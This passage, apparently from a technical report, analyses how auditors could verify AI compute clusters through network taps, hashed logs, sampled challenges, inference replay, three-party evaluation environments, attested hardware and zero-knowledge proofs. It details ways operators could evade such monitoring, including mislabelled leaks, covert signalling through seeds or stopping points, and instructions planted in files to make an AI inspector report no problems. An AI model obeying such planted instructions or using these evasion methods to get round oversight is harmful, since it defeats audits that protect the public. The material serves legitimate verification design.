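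On a busy link, pieces of many answers would be interleaved. A full 100-gigabit link carries 62.5 million 200-byte messages a second, and a model takes around 30 milliseconds to produce the next token of an answer, so nearly two million other messages would pass between one token and the next. A group of 150 frames could easily contain pieces of 150 different answers, in which case opening it would require 150 prompts. The tap could avoid this by keeping a separate running hash for each connection, but it would need more memory and its logic would be harder to inspect.

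The auditor does not have to trust the manifest, because the evaluation environment detects any false label as soon as it opens the traffic the label describes.

### Private and public manifests

Cankaya suggests that the operator could write two versions of the manifest. The private manifest goes only to the evaluation environment and can include the tokens, along with samples of the model's intermediate calculations to support the claim. The public manifest is optional and goes to the auditor. It contains only broad labels, for example identifying one range of hashes as an answer to a prompt and the next as a file download.

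Labels let the auditor concentrate on the riskiest traffic, such as large outgoing files that might be model weights, rather than having to challenge long runs of hashes and hope that they contain complete files. The auditor should still make some challenges without regard to the labels, because otherwise an operator could label a stolen model as chatbot answers and expect little scrutiny.

Labels also reveal business information, such as how the cluster divides its time between serving customers and other work, and when that changes. They can show the size of a file quite precisely, because a group of 100 full-sized Ethernet frames holds at most 150 kilobytes. A one-terabyte model would span about 6.7 million such groups, and a rival could estimate its number of weights fairly well from its size.

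To reveal less, the operator could use a few broad categories or publish the labels after a delay. It could also keep all labels inside the evaluation environment, which could select a random file transfer whenever the auditor asked for one. Labels for whole ranges of hashes work only if different kinds of traffic cross the link separately. If a range includes both chatbot answers and pieces of a file, the operator can label it only as mixed.

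### How long to keep the data

Cankaya and colleagues do not set a retention period. The operator must keep the data for as long as the agreement requires, or as long as it wants to be able to prove compliance. In a note, Cankaya expects that it will be technically possible for operators to store chatbot traffic, training data and some saved models indefinitely. But the estimate of less than 1 per cent covers only one year. Storing five years of payloads at the upper limit would require €112.5 million worth of drives, over 2 per cent of the price of a cluster half as expensive as Colossus 1.

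Nextgov's *CISA Tells Agencies What to Prioritize to Meet Cybersecurity Log Mandate* (2023) describes a 2021 US government rule that called for civilian agencies to keep event logs for 30 months but full packet capture, meaning copies of the traffic itself, for only 72 hours. For the example cluster, 72 hours of payloads would fill about 370 drives. Those copies would help investigators if a break-in were discovered the same week, but an audit in September couldn't use them to check a request made in March.

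The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued the replacement, *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility*, on 22 May 2026. The memorandum says that keeping vast quantities of logging data "without clear utility" had been neither feasible nor cost-effective for most agencies. Agencies must now keep logs immediately searchable for six months and retrievable for a year. The memorandum calls for logs that support tasks such as identifying users and finding the source and destination of traffic, but it does not mention packet capture.

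This is more useful as a warning about cost than as a model for AI agreements, because agencies keep logs to investigate attacks by outsiders and can trust their own summaries of events. An auditor who suspects the operator cannot rely on the operator's summaries, so the original data remain useful for as long as the auditor may challenge those summaries.

As a compromise, the operator could keep all the data for a year and a random sample after that. At the end of the year, the auditor would choose 1 per cent of the hashes, and the operator could delete the data behind the others. Each older year would then need about €225,000 of drives. The sample would still be large enough to expose sustained cheating, but it would be of little use for following up a late tip about one particular night.

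### Deleting one customer's data

Customers may have a legal right to have their data deleted sooner. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation bars companies from keeping personal data longer than their purpose requires. It also gives people a right to erasure, except where EU or national law obliges a company to keep the data. A treaty might therefore need domestic legislation before an operator could lawfully refuse a customer's request. Cankaya's note says only that the legal position will vary from case to case.

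Deletion does far more damage to a log than the number of requests suggests. If customers delete 1 per cent of answers, and each group holds 100 frames from different answers, the share of groups that the operator can no longer open is

$$1-0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$$

Two-stage hashing would limit the damage if each frame had its own secret random value. When a customer asked for deletion, the operator would erase the frame and keep its 32-byte hash, which is enough to check the rest of the group. But if the operator could derive the secret value again from a stored seed, it could still test guesses about the deleted text, and a court might not accept that as erasure.

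A cheating operator could also falsely claim that a customer had asked it to delete the records of a forbidden job. The agreement could prohibit deletion for the first few months, or require the evaluation environment to check the frames before the operator erases them.

### The risk of storing everything

A store of this kind would hold, perhaps for years, every question customers asked and every answer they received, along with any program code or model weights that crossed the link. Many operators would otherwise delete some of this material. Cankaya requires that monitoring not make a data centre less secure, and in his design the confidential data never leave the building, even in encrypted form. But a thief who broke into the store could take far more than one who intercepted a day's traffic.

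Audits read little of the store, so the operator can reduce this risk by limiting how much data leaves it. An audit that opens 3,200 groups of 100 short messages reads 64 megabytes. The store could accept new data over a one-way link and release records only to the evaluation environment, through a connection limited to one gigabyte a day. At that rate, copying the full 1,260 petabytes would take more than three million years. A gigabyte still holds about five million tokens, enough to expose many private conversations, so the operator would also need to encrypt the drives, keep the keys elsewhere and control who can request records.

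## Sampling entries and re-running the declared work

An auditor opens only a tiny part of the stored traffic and has to draw a conclusion about the rest. Simple statistics allow this if the auditor samples entries fairly and replay exposes every false entry in the sample, but neither condition is easy to meet.

### How many entries to challenge

Suppose a share $p$ of the entries in a log is false, meaning that the work the operator declared would not reproduce them. A randomly chosen entry is genuine with probability $1-p$. If the auditor draws $n$ entries independently, the chance that all of them are genuine is $(1-p)^n$, so the chance of drawing at least one false entry is

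$$P = 1-(1-p)^n$$

With $p$ at 0.1 per cent, 3,200 challenges give the 96 per cent chance mentioned earlier, whatever the size of the cluster. Solving for $n$ gives the number of challenges needed for a 95 per cent chance:

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

Cankaya uses the same relation to calculate that an auditor who finds no false entries in 100 checks can be 95 per cent confident that no more than 2.95 per cent of the entries are false. The limit falls to 0.3 per cent after 1,000 clean checks and 0.03 per cent after 10,000.

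An audit of 3,200 requests is cheap. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* assumes an average request of 6,000 tokens, including the answer, and a model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token. At about two operations per parameter, replay takes

$$2 \times 10^{11} \times 3{,}200 \times 6{,}000 \approx 3.8\times10^{18} \text{ operations}$$

Three server processors could do this in a day, but it would take at least 30 processors if they also had to imitate the rounding of AI chips. A hashing group may contain pieces of 100 answers, but the evaluation environment can recompute the group's hash and then replay only one answer, chosen at random.

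The 3,200 requests in the estimate come from 50 batches of 64, where a batch is a set of requests that the chips process together. This is a weaker check than drawing 3,200 requests separately. If an operator falsified one whole batch in every thousand, the auditor would have only 50 chances to hit one and would succeed about 5 per cent of the time. Taking one request from each of 3,200 batches would be better. In software this need not take more computation, because the paper found that a request's result can depend on the size of its batch but never on the other requests' contents.

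An imperfect check also weakens the audit. If replay detects only a fraction $d$ of the false entries sampled, $pd$ replaces $p$ in the formula. With $d$ at 60 per cent, the 96 per cent chance falls to 85 per cent.

### Finding one large leak

Suppose an operator sends out a one-terabyte model once, under a false description. The example cluster of Cankaya and colleagues sends 40 gigabytes a second at full load, so the transfer could take 25 seconds. As a share of a year's traffic, that is

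$$\frac{25}{31{,}536{,}000} \approx 8\times10^{-7}$$

An audit of 3,200 random challenges would have a 0.25 per cent chance of finding it. Raising that chance to 95 per cent would take about 3.8 million challenges. Given the computation per request above, replaying that many would occupy roughly 100 processors for a year, a small share of a 100,000-chip cluster. But the evaluation environment would also have to open 76 gigabytes of traffic, plus the prompts, which would put far more confidential data at risk.

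Sampling by time works somewhat better against a fast leak. If the auditor challenges one entry in every 12.5-second window, a leak that fills the link for 25 seconds must cover at least one whole window, so 2.5 million challenges are certain to hit it. The advantage disappears if the operator spreads the transfer over months. Timing helps more if a whistle-blower tells the auditor that the leak happened during a particular eight-hour night, because about 3,450 challenges within that night then give a 95 per cent chance of hitting it.

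Sampling by volume corrects a bias towards small messages. File transfers usually fill their frames with about 1,500 bytes, while a one-token message takes 200. If every frame has the same chance of selection, a terabyte in full frames makes up about one ten-millionth of the year's frames, and the auditor would need 28 million challenges. Giving each byte an equal chance brings the number of challenges back to 3.8 million. The tap would have to log the number of bytes in each group. The operator can check that number, so the tap could not hide a message in it, but the auditor would learn something from it about the kind of traffic.

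The auditor can use the labels in the manifest to sample by type. If file transfers account for 1 per cent of traffic and the operator has labelled the leak as a file transfer, 38,000 challenges among the files are enough. The auditor could also ask for a check of every outgoing file above a certain size. An operator can avoid both checks by labelling the leaked model as chatbot answers, but replay would then reject all of those answers.

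Hiding the model in small pieces inside real answers would make it easier to find, if replay is exact. If the stolen data took up 1 per cent of each affected group, it would spread over 100 times as many groups, and 38,000 random challenges would be enough. The hardest leak to find by sampling is therefore a compact one with a false label, and if the parties to an agreement fear even one such leak, they need other defences as well.

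### Who picks the challenges, and when

An operator that knew which entries the auditor would check could record those accurately and falsify the rest. For example, if the auditor always challenged every thousandth hash, the operator could falsify the entries in between. The log head, the manifest and all the replay settings must therefore be fixed before anyone draws the challenges.

The settings include the random seed, a number from which software generates the random choices in a model's answer. If the operator could choose the seed after a challenge, it could try millions and might find one with which an approved model gives the first few tokens of a forbidden answer. Letting the operator choose the seed beforehand is also dangerous, because it could generate an answer with 1,000 different seeds and send the version whose wording carries the right hidden signal. That conveys up to ten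 bits per answer, and replay would confirm every token. Deriving the seeds from random numbers that neither side controls would be safer.

In Cankaya's design the auditor picks the challenges. An auditor that wants business secrets might use this power to pull a rival company's product launch, or one important customer's conversations, into the evaluation environment again and again, hoping for a flaw that lets something out. To prevent such targeting, the two sides could pick the challenges together. The coin-flip protocol that Cankaya and colleagues designed for network headers would work equally well here and would give the two sides a shared random number $s$. If the log has $N$ entries, challenge number $j$ goes to entry

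$$i_j = H(s \,\|\, j) \bmod N$$

Both sides can calculate the list, but neither can control what is on it. If the operator sees the auditor's number and then refuses to reveal its own, the refusal could count as a failed challenge under the agreement.

A purely random draw would prevent the auditor from following up a tip, so a reasonable compromise is to give the auditor a quota of challenges to target. Out of 3,200 challenges, the parties might draw 3,000 jointly, which still gives a 95 per cent chance of detecting a 0.1 per cent share of false entries. The auditor would choose the other 200, with a limit on how many may concern one customer. But 200 challenges would find the leak on a known night only 16 per cent of the time. The auditor might need the right to save up unused challenges, or to ask for more when it can show a neutral party its reasons.

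### Why a repeat run can give different numbers

Replay is complicated because a model doesn't always give the same output for the same input. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) cites a test in which a large Qwen model received the same input 1,000 times, with random sampling switched off, and produced 80 different outputs.

The cause is rounding. Computers store most of a model's numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of additions matters. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 changes nothing. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. A model makes billions of such additions. A tiny difference can occasionally change which token the model picks, and then the rest of its output may differ too.

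For an exact rerun, an operator has to declare the exact weights and the facts that determine the order of the arithmetic and the rounding. The type of chip matters because its circuits add numbers in fixed groups. On Nvidia's A100, for instance, one unit adds eight products to a running total at a time. The software versions determine which routine divides up each large multiplication, and the parallel layout determines which chip calculates which part. The number of requests in a batch changes the shape of the multiplication, and the software may pick a different routine for a different shape.

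*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification* adds that when a system processes new prompts and unfinished answers in the same step, the operator must also record each request's stage and length. Replaying the choice of tokens requires the seed and the sampling settings as well.

### Replay with a tolerance

One response to rounding is to accept small differences. *DiFR* tests two ways of doing this. For the method called Token-DiFR, the checker needs only the model, the prompt, the answer and the seed. A language model gives every possible token a score $\ell_i$. Common software then adds a random number $g_i$, multiplied by a setting called the temperature, $T$, and picks the token with the highest total:

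$$z_i = \ell_i + T g_i$$

With the same seed, the checker gets the same random numbers. It passes the whole answer through the model at once, which is often three to five times faster than generating it, and calculates how far the recorded token $t$ fell short of the winner:

$$\text{margin} = \max_i z_i - z_t$$

The margin is zero when both sides pick the same token, as they did more than 98 per cent of the time. If rounding reversed a near-tie, the margin might be 0.01. A token from another model could have a margin of several points. The method averages the margins over many tokens, with a cap on extreme values.

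Karvonen and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B on 2,000 prompts, in nine configurations each. Some configurations were honest but used different chips, layouts or software. Others had a deliberate fault, such as weights cut from 16 bits to 4. The table gives results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest case. The scores cover only thresholds that wrongly flag at most 1 per cent of honest samples. A score of 1 means perfect separation from honest runs, and 0.5 means no better than guessing.

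| Deviation from the declared set-up | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 3,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong seed | 0.998 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 4-bit weights | 0.792 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 8-bit storage of the model's working memory | 0.537 | 0.718 | 0.930 | 1.000 |
| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.499 | 0.498 | 0.498 | 0.498 |

The abstract reports a value above 0.999 for 4-bit weights within 300 tokens, but that figure covers all false-alarm rates. Under the 1 per cent limit, the value at 300 tokens is 0.977. This test did not detect the temperature change because the honest runs came from a mixture of chips and varied too much. When the checker used the same chips, layout and software as the operator, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect it.

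An average answer of 600 tokens is too short to reveal the subtler changes. The auditor would have to pool many answers, and the result would reflect the operator's general practice rather than one challenged entry. The detection formula does not apply to such changes, because it relies on a single false entry being enough. Even a 1 per cent false-alarm rate would produce about 32 alarms in 3,200 separate checks of honest work.

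The researchers also tried the method on five public services running Llama 3.1 8B. Two of the services that deviated most wrapped the customer's question in an older template, which probably explains much of the difference. An honest cluster operator could fail the same way if its manifest left out the template or a hidden system prompt.

The other method, Activation-DiFR, compares intermediate results of the calculation. The operator stores a short, compressed fingerprint of these results for some of the tokens. This method is much more sensitive, and two tokens were enough to detect 4-bit weights nearly every time. But it doesn't show that the model wrote the text, because an operator could write any message, run the approved model over it and store correct fingerprints. To detect smuggled data, the auditor needs the check on how the model chose its tokens.

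Any tolerance leaves some room for hidden messages. Cankaya and colleagues put that room at about 0.1 bits per token and use this figure to estimate 40 megabits a second for a large cluster.

### Replay to the last bit

*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification* tried to remove the tolerance. It used two common inference programs, vLLM and Hugging Face Transformers, unmodified and without their slower repeatable modes. With chip type, software, layout, number format and batch size held fixed, repeated runs matched bit for bit. The tests included models from the Mistral, Qwen, Kimi, DeepSeek and GLM families, usually with inputs of about 10,000 tokens. Seven Nvidia products were each tested ten times with one Qwen model, and each produced identical results every time. Results from an H100 also matched those from an H200, which has the same kind of arithmetic circuits, but not those from an A100.

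The exceptions came from routines that let many parts of a chip add to the same total in whatever order they finish. The paper found these routines only in some software for models with weights stored as small integers. In a group of large models, only Kimi-K2-Thinking gave different results each time. Switching to another routine fixed the problem for Qwen3 8B.

An auditor may not have the operator's chips, so the paper also describes a program that imitates their rounding on ordinary processors. For Qwen3 4B, it exactly reproduced 71 million intermediate values from one of the model's attention blocks. It matched individual blocks on four Nvidia chips, but the test of the whole model covered only the A100 and inputs of up to 250 tokens. On the H100 with a 100-token input, 37.9 per cent of the values in one step did not match, because Nvidia's software used a proprietary routine that the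 program did not model. The mismatch did not occur at the longer inputs tested.

These are good results for a first emulator, but they come from one small model, which is very different from the systems an agreement would cover. The emulator cannot yet handle models that send each token through only some of their parts, as most leading models do, although the paper found no new kind of arithmetic in this design. Chips from other makers would need their own profiles.

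*Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) instead describes models that run entirely on integers. Integers add up to the same total in any order, so these models give identical results on different hardware. The operator would have to run its models in this form from the start. The paper presents verification as future work and does not give a full protocol.

### How far replay covers training

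Neither DiFR nor the bit-exact tests cover training. Training includes a backward pass, which calculates how to adjust each weight. Some of the usual routines for this pass add numbers in an unpredictable order, so results can differ slightly between runs. DeepSeek uses repeatable alternatives, but repeating a whole training run would still take about as much computation as the original.

*Trusting What You Cannot See* proposes dividing fine-tuning into blocks. The company records hashes of the values at each block's boundaries, and a checker can start from one boundary, repeat the block and compare the result. Each block can be checked independently, so many machines can work in parallel. The comparison allows for rounding differences, which makes it closer to DiFR than to exact replay.

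A successful check of one block shows that the declared data and starting weights lead to the declared result, but not that the company used those weights at the beginning of the run. To establish that, the auditor must check that the end of each block matches the start of the next, back to a model whose origin the auditor accepts. In a cluster, the auditor would also want the values at these boundaries to agree with traffic that a tap recorded at the time. An edge tap would usually capture none of these values, so this audit needs taps on storage or between the machines that train the model together.

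### Work that leaves no traffic

When exact replay succeeds, the auditor knows that the declared model turns the declared input into the recorded output, so the output was not substituted. The prompt could still carry a hidden meaning, since Cankaya and colleagues leave prompts unrestricted because customers can write whatever they like. Replay also does not show what else the machines were doing at the time.

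An operator might train a forbidden model on spare chips and keep it inside the building, or run a secret analysis whose result is a single yes or no. It could send out such a result by faking a breakdown partway through an answer. Replay would match the answer up to the point where it stops, and the operator can choose that point to encode the result. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a choice among 8,000 possible stopping points carries 13 bits. They expect about 96 failures a day for 200,000 chips, which would give roughly one kilobit a day. They suggest that enough successful replays would show that the cluster had no time for hidden work, but this follows only if the auditor also knows how long the declared work should have taken.

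Memory challenges test what a machine is holding in memory. In Cankaya's proposal, a nearby device fills the machine's memory with incompressible random data, then requests the contents of random locations. If the operator had kept a hidden model in 1 per cent of the memory, that share of the random data would be missing, and 300 queries would detect this with 95 per cent probability.

The operator could move the displaced data to another machine and fetch them when asked, so the answers must arrive quickly. Local memory responds in about 100 nanoseconds, while a request to another server takes one to two microseconds. The operator must also be unable to recreate the random data from a short formula within the time limit. Filling a pod's working memory would take tens of minutes, and filling its solid-state drives would take hours, during which the machines could not serve customers. Afterwards,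 the operator would have to reload everything through a tapped link. Cankaya knows of no demonstration that a probe on the network can distinguish one server's memory from another's. Most earlier methods put the probe inside or right beside the machine, which would be expensive in a large cluster.

Accounting for machine time addresses hidden work more directly, by comparing an estimate of how much the cluster could have produced with what the operator declared. For example, the pod of 256 chips in Cankaya's cost estimate can generate 385,000 tokens a second. If the manifest lists 300,000, then 22 per cent of the pod's capacity is unexplained. This gap sets an upper limit on how much hidden work was possible, but it is not evidence of cheating, because the operator may have had fewer customers that night.

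Even a small gap can matter. Five per cent of a 100,000-chip cluster is 5,000 chips, which could complete about $1.6\times10^{25}$ operations in 90 days if each did $4\times10^{14}$ useful operations a second. That is more than the $10^{25}$ threshold at which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. A count of tokens can also miss spare capacity. Chips that generate text spend much of their time waiting for data from memory, so their arithmetic circuits may be partly idle even when the cluster is producing tokens at its highest rate. Cankaya therefore wants a simulation that tracks memory space, memory speed and arithmetic together. He mentions work by others on this, which was unpublished when he wrote.

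Exact replay could supply one figure for such a simulation, the actual batch size. If an operator added eight secret requests to a declared batch of 64, the actual batch size would be 72, and the rounding might reveal this. The signal is unreliable. In the bit-exact tests, neighbouring batch sizes sometimes produced identical results, and for prompts above about 4,000 tokens, batch size stopped affecting the results while the model was reading the prompt. The signal also disappears if the replay tolerates the differences between two types of chip. DeepSeek-V4's software gives the same result at every batch size, which makes replay easier but removes the signal. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification* suggests that an agreement could require software whose rounding depends on facts such as batch size, so that the auditor can check them.

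## Checking confidential data without showing them to the auditor

To replay an answer, a checker needs the customer's prompt, the recorded answer and the model's weights, but the auditor is not allowed to see any of them. The three main solutions are to run the check on computers in a sealed room, to run it on a protected chip, or to have the operator supply a mathematical proof. In each case the auditor should learn only the result, although the hashes reveal some information before any challenge.

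### What the flow of hashes reveals

If every hash covers 100 frames, the number of hashes per second directly measures traffic. The example cluster of 100,000 chips sends 2 million a second at full load. If that drops to 800,000 at the same hours every day, the auditor can guess when most customers are asleep, and so roughly where they live. The rate also reveals outages and product launches, as do the entry counts in log heads. Taps between machines could reveal more, because machines that train a model together exchange gradients in regular bursts, and the interval between bursts shows how long each training step takes.

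The tap can hide the rhythm of the traffic by adding the same blank entries that would hide its volume from witnesses, so that it always sends 2 million hashes a second. This needs no more storage than a cluster that is always busy.

If half the entries are blank, the auditor needs twice as many challenges to find the same false traffic. The check must report a blank as being in order, like any genuine entry, because if it identified the blanks, 3,200 random challenges would reveal the cluster's average load to within about two percentage points.

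A simpler option is for the operator's forwarding equipment to release the hashes in batches or at random times, as Cankaya's design allows. With one release a day, the auditor sees only a daily total. But the auditor would then have no evidence of the day's traffic until the release, and the operator could destroy it before then and claim it was an accident. To prevent this, the tap could immediately send the auditor a hash of each log head, as it would for witnesses.

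Hiding the volume also prevents the auditor from comparing the declared work with the cluster's capacity. That comparison would have to be done inside the building, with only a yes or no reported to the auditor. Hiding the timing of the hashes achieves little if the agreement also gives the auditor power sensors, because electricity use follows much the same pattern.

### Three computers that must agree

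The evaluation environment in Cankaya's design contains at least three small computer clusters. The operator trusts one, the auditor trusts another, and a third party trusts a third. The clusters come from different suppliers and share as little code as possible, so that one flaw is unlikely to affect them all. Together they might fill three server racks inside the operator's data centre, with no connection to its other machines.

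Suppose the auditor challenges the hash that covers part of the March chatbot exchange. The challenge enters over a one-way fibre, which has a laser but no light sensor at the sending end, and a sensor but no laser at the receiving end. The operator uses splitters at both ends to check for light travelling the wrong way.

The operator then supplies the original data, the manifest entry and the replay settings. Splitters deliver identical copies to the three clusters, and each one recomputes the hash and reassembles the exchange. Replay needs fast AI chips, which are too complex for anyone to inspect fully. Each cluster therefore has a small, simple control computer that gives the fast machine the model, prompt and settings, then compares the machine's answer with the recorded one itself. A compromised machine cannot fake a match because it never receives the recorded answer.

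Next, the clusters screen the exchange for forbidden uses. The auditor may write new screening software at any time, but a program could leak confidential data through its results, for example by reporting "no violation" whenever some secret bit is zero. The control computers can refuse to run a program unless both sides have signed it, so the operator can inspect it first. The operator cannot then change past traffic to pass the new test, because the hashes of that traffic are already fixed.

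Finally, the clusters compare verdicts, and a result leaves only if all three match. The operator's equipment sends it at a fixed time, and both sides receive the same signal. Requiring all three to match protects the operator's secrets, because the auditor and the third party cannot outvote the operator to release anything. The rule also lets the operator's cluster block an unwelcome verdict, so Cankaya treats every disagreement as grounds for an investigation.

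As with the tap, a deliberate fault leaks one bit if there is only one result to block. But if the environment releases 3,200 results separately, the auditor's cluster can choose which to block, and that choice carries

$$\log_2 3{,}200 \approx 11.6 \text{ bits}$$

Releasing one combined result for the whole audit brings the leak back to one bit.

CIVET and TRIS are two earlier information barriers for nuclear warheads. According to Cankaya, CIVET runs jointly developed software on hardware simple enough for both sides to inspect, and shows inspectors only whether the warhead passes. TRIS uses custom hardware for a single operation, the analysis of a compressed radiation spectrum. An AI evaluation environment has to be programmable, like CIVET, because the rules and models will change. But hardware that simple could not replay a large language model, so Cankaya's three clusters rely on mutual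 checking instead of joint inspection.

Some evidence suggests that a simple device can guard a complex one. In TrustGuard, a research prototype that Cankaya describes, a small gatekeeper repeats a processor's arithmetic before letting the processor's output leave. The gatekeeper took only 3,543 lines of hardware code. Aircraft and railways have long relied on computers that compare results, though mainly to catch faults rather than sabotage.

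The evaluation environment is so far only a design. It is a more attractive target than the tap, because the auditor's machines hold the operator's weights and customers' messages while they run. Cankaya warns that a leak of even a few bits from it could matter. He has not settled how to install and power the machines or how large a leak to tolerate. The auditor's drives would presumably have to stay in the building or be destroyed there.

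### Trusting the chip instead

Confidential computing needs only one machine. Its processor has a trusted execution environment, the protected area described earlier, and attestation lets outsiders check which program is running inside. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) describes the three checks an outsider makes. The chip's signature on the attestation report must trace back to the manufacturer. The measurement, a hash of the program and its settings, must match an approved version. The report must also contain a random number that the outsider has just supplied, which shows that the report is new.

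Bicakci's system is for public agencies that use a language model to help judge grant applications. It produces a signed record that links a hash of the application, a measurement of the model and scoring rules, and the evaluation. A cluster audit could link a challenged traffic hash, the checking program and the verdict in the same way. The record would prove that the approved program processed the right data and that nobody altered its output but, as Bicakci stresses, not that the program's judgement was correct.

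The auditor has to trust the chip's maker and its signing keys, and also the chip's resistance to attack. *Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) lists several known kinds of attack on protected hardware. Some measure the hardware's power use or memory timing. Others, such as Spectre and Foreshadow, exploit traces that a processor leaves when it runs instructions ahead of time.

The consequences of such a break depend on where the machine is. In ordinary cloud computing, the machine's owner might read a customer's data. In an audit on the operator's premises, the operator already has the data, and the greater danger is a false verdict. An operator that extracted the chip's signing key could attest to checks that never took place. The auditor's fresh random number would not prevent this, since the operator could sign that too. If the machine were in the auditor's building, the same kinds of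 attack could expose the operator's traffic.

Manufacturers can repair a flaw in attested hardware once someone publishes it, but a state that finds one has a strong incentive to keep it secret. For rival states, attested hardware is therefore better used as one of the clusters in an evaluation environment than as a replacement for that environment.

### An inspector with four answers

Replay can show which model wrote an answer, but not whether the answer helped someone run a covert influence campaign. Questions like this require judgement. In Agentic Witnessing, a language model inside a protected area reads the confidential files and may answer only true, false, unsure or error. Rowstron calls this model the auditor, but we call it the inspector to distinguish it from the party that asks the questions.

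Before the first question, the operator gives the inspector a list with a hash of every file. The inspector can then list, search and read the files. If a file no longer matches its hash, the audit stops. A simple filter blocks everything except the four permitted answers. The operator and the inspector both sign a hash chain of their exchanges. The inspector writes its reasons in a report that only the operator can decrypt.

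An answer with four possible values carries at most two bits, so Rowstron's example limit of 40 questions caps a session at 80 bits. He argues that this is too little to reconstruct a 256-bit encryption key, but an auditor who could aim every question at the same key would need only four sessions. One such session would put a 128-bit key at risk, because knowing 80 of its bits leaves only $2^{48}$ possibilities, few enough for a computer to try them all.

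Rowstron tested the system on the published code of 21 computer science papers, treating the code as private. For each paper, five broad questions led to between 23 and 54 questions for the inspector, and the audit took about 20 to 85 minutes. When he paired each codebase with the wrong paper, the system correctly found in all 21 cases that the code did not implement the paper and had not produced its results.

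The system was less reliable on matters of opinion. The other three questions concerned only the code, such as whether it seemed complete and of good quality, and 18 of the 63 answers to them changed between the two runs. For a project called StreamBox, the system rated the code as complete and of prototype quality, while a coding tool with full access reported that the source files were empty skeletons. An auditor who sees only one-word answers would struggle to notice such a mistake.

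The test did not show that the files stayed secret, because Rowstron emulated the necessary protection, which his processor lacked, and the inspector used Google's Gemini over the internet. A smaller model could run entirely inside the protected area but would probably judge less well.

The operator could also plant instructions in its files telling the inspector to report no problems. Rowstron accepts that he cannot prevent this, and relies on the signed transcript to preserve evidence of the attempt. Customers could plant such instructions in a traffic log too. Before the model reads the text, Bicakci's system removes invisible characters and flags anything that looks like a command. A cluster audit would also need to keep the original bytes, because only those match the logged hash.

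### Proving a computation without showing it

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing why. For example, the operator might prove that a model matching a published commitment turns a hidden prompt into a hidden answer. A false statement has almost no chance of passing, and the auditor learns nothing about the hidden data beyond what the statement implies. The auditor's devices do not have to handle the traffic during the check.

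A classic test of matrix multiplication, which makes up most of a language model's work, shows how a quick check can expose a false result. Suppose the operator claims that $AB = C$, where each matrix has 10,000 rows and columns. Repeating the multiplication takes $10^{12}$ steps. The auditor can instead pick a random column of numbers $r$ and test whether

$$A(Br) = Cr$$

which takes about $3\times10^8$ steps. If the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a prime $p$, a false $C$ passes with probability at most $1/p$. For a 31-bit prime, that is about one in two billion.

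This test still shows the matrices to the auditor. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes how proof systems avoid this. The operator commits to the weights and all the intermediate values. The sumcheck method then checks a claim about a sum of $2^n$ terms in $n$ short rounds, each with a random challenge, after which the operator proves one small claim about the committed values. For functions that are awkward to express as sums, the operator proves that each input and its output appear together in a fixed table. Random masks hide whatever the proof would otherwise reveal.

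### How long proofs take

For years, the main obstacle was that proofs took too long to compute. In 2024 a system called zkLLM needed 803 seconds on a single Nvidia A100 to prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. Even at that speed, checking small samples would be practical. Cankaya calculates that 100 such chips, in a fleet of 200,000, could prove about 11,000 requests a day. If none failed, an auditor could be 95 per cent confident that no more than 0.028 per cent of that day's requests were false.

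Newer systems are much faster. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reports proving 4,096 tokens from a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds on one graphics card, for 6.4 cents. An audit of 3,200 such requests would take one card about three and a half days and cost roughly $205.

Each of Solberg's proofs reveals a little about the model's weights, so the proofs are not zero-knowledge. He estimates that about 20,000 proofs would expose a closed model. At 3,200 proofs per audit, that would take six or seven audits. He presents the system as suitable for models whose weights are already public.

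Anthropic's FlashProve hides the model's weights. *Maverick* (2026), a paper on a different way to verify a model's output, reports that FlashProve took 58.8 seconds on an H100 to prove the next token after a 1,024-token prompt. The model was a version of Llama 4 with about 400 billion parameters, 16 billion of them active for each token. Solberg reports about 111 tokens a second in batches of 24, or 9 seconds per prompt. He says FlashProve does not check the random choices in an answer, so an operator could still hide a message in them.

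| Prover | Model size | What it proved | Time on one chip | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM, 2024 | 13 billion | One pass over 2,048 tokens | 803 seconds | Yes |
| Solberg's prover, 2026 | 32 billion | A sequence of 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds | No |
| FlashProve, 2026 | 400 billion, 16 billion used per token | The next token after 1,024 | 58.8 seconds, or about 9 in batches | Yes |

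The chips and tasks differ, so the table shows the general direction better than it ranks the systems.

Arithmetic is now a bigger problem than speed. Proof systems work with whole numbers, while AI chips round decimals. Solberg had to convert the model to whole-number arithmetic, and its preferred next token then matched the original's at only 86.3 per cent of positions, a difference of about 82 tokens in a 600-token answer. An operator that served customers with the original model would therefore fail an exact proof even if its traffic were honest. It would have to serve them with the converted model, or the proof would have to allow some mismatches, which leaves room for hidden messages.

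Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, claims to prove responses from ordinary floating-point serving. One proof for a 0.6-billion-parameter model took 450 seconds. The claim needs confirmation because it comes from a single independent researcher and part of the argument that the proofs reveal nothing is still open.

A cluster audit also needs to link the proof to the log. The operator must show both that a model could have produced an answer and that this answer is in the logged traffic, so the proof has to include the tap's hash. Judging by Solberg's figures, this would probably add little time. Each 64-byte step of the BLAKE3 hash function adds 2.8 microseconds to a proof, so a group of 150 one-token messages would add about 1.4 milliseconds. Solberg's system does not make this link, and the operator would also have to prove which frames held the answer.

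### Joining proofs to the network log

*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) proposes combining proofs with network taps to check training. Proving every step directly would be far too slow, because a frontier training run has millions of steps. Xia and colleagues cite a system that takes two to four minutes to prove one step of a light form of fine-tuning, about a thousand times as long as the step itself.

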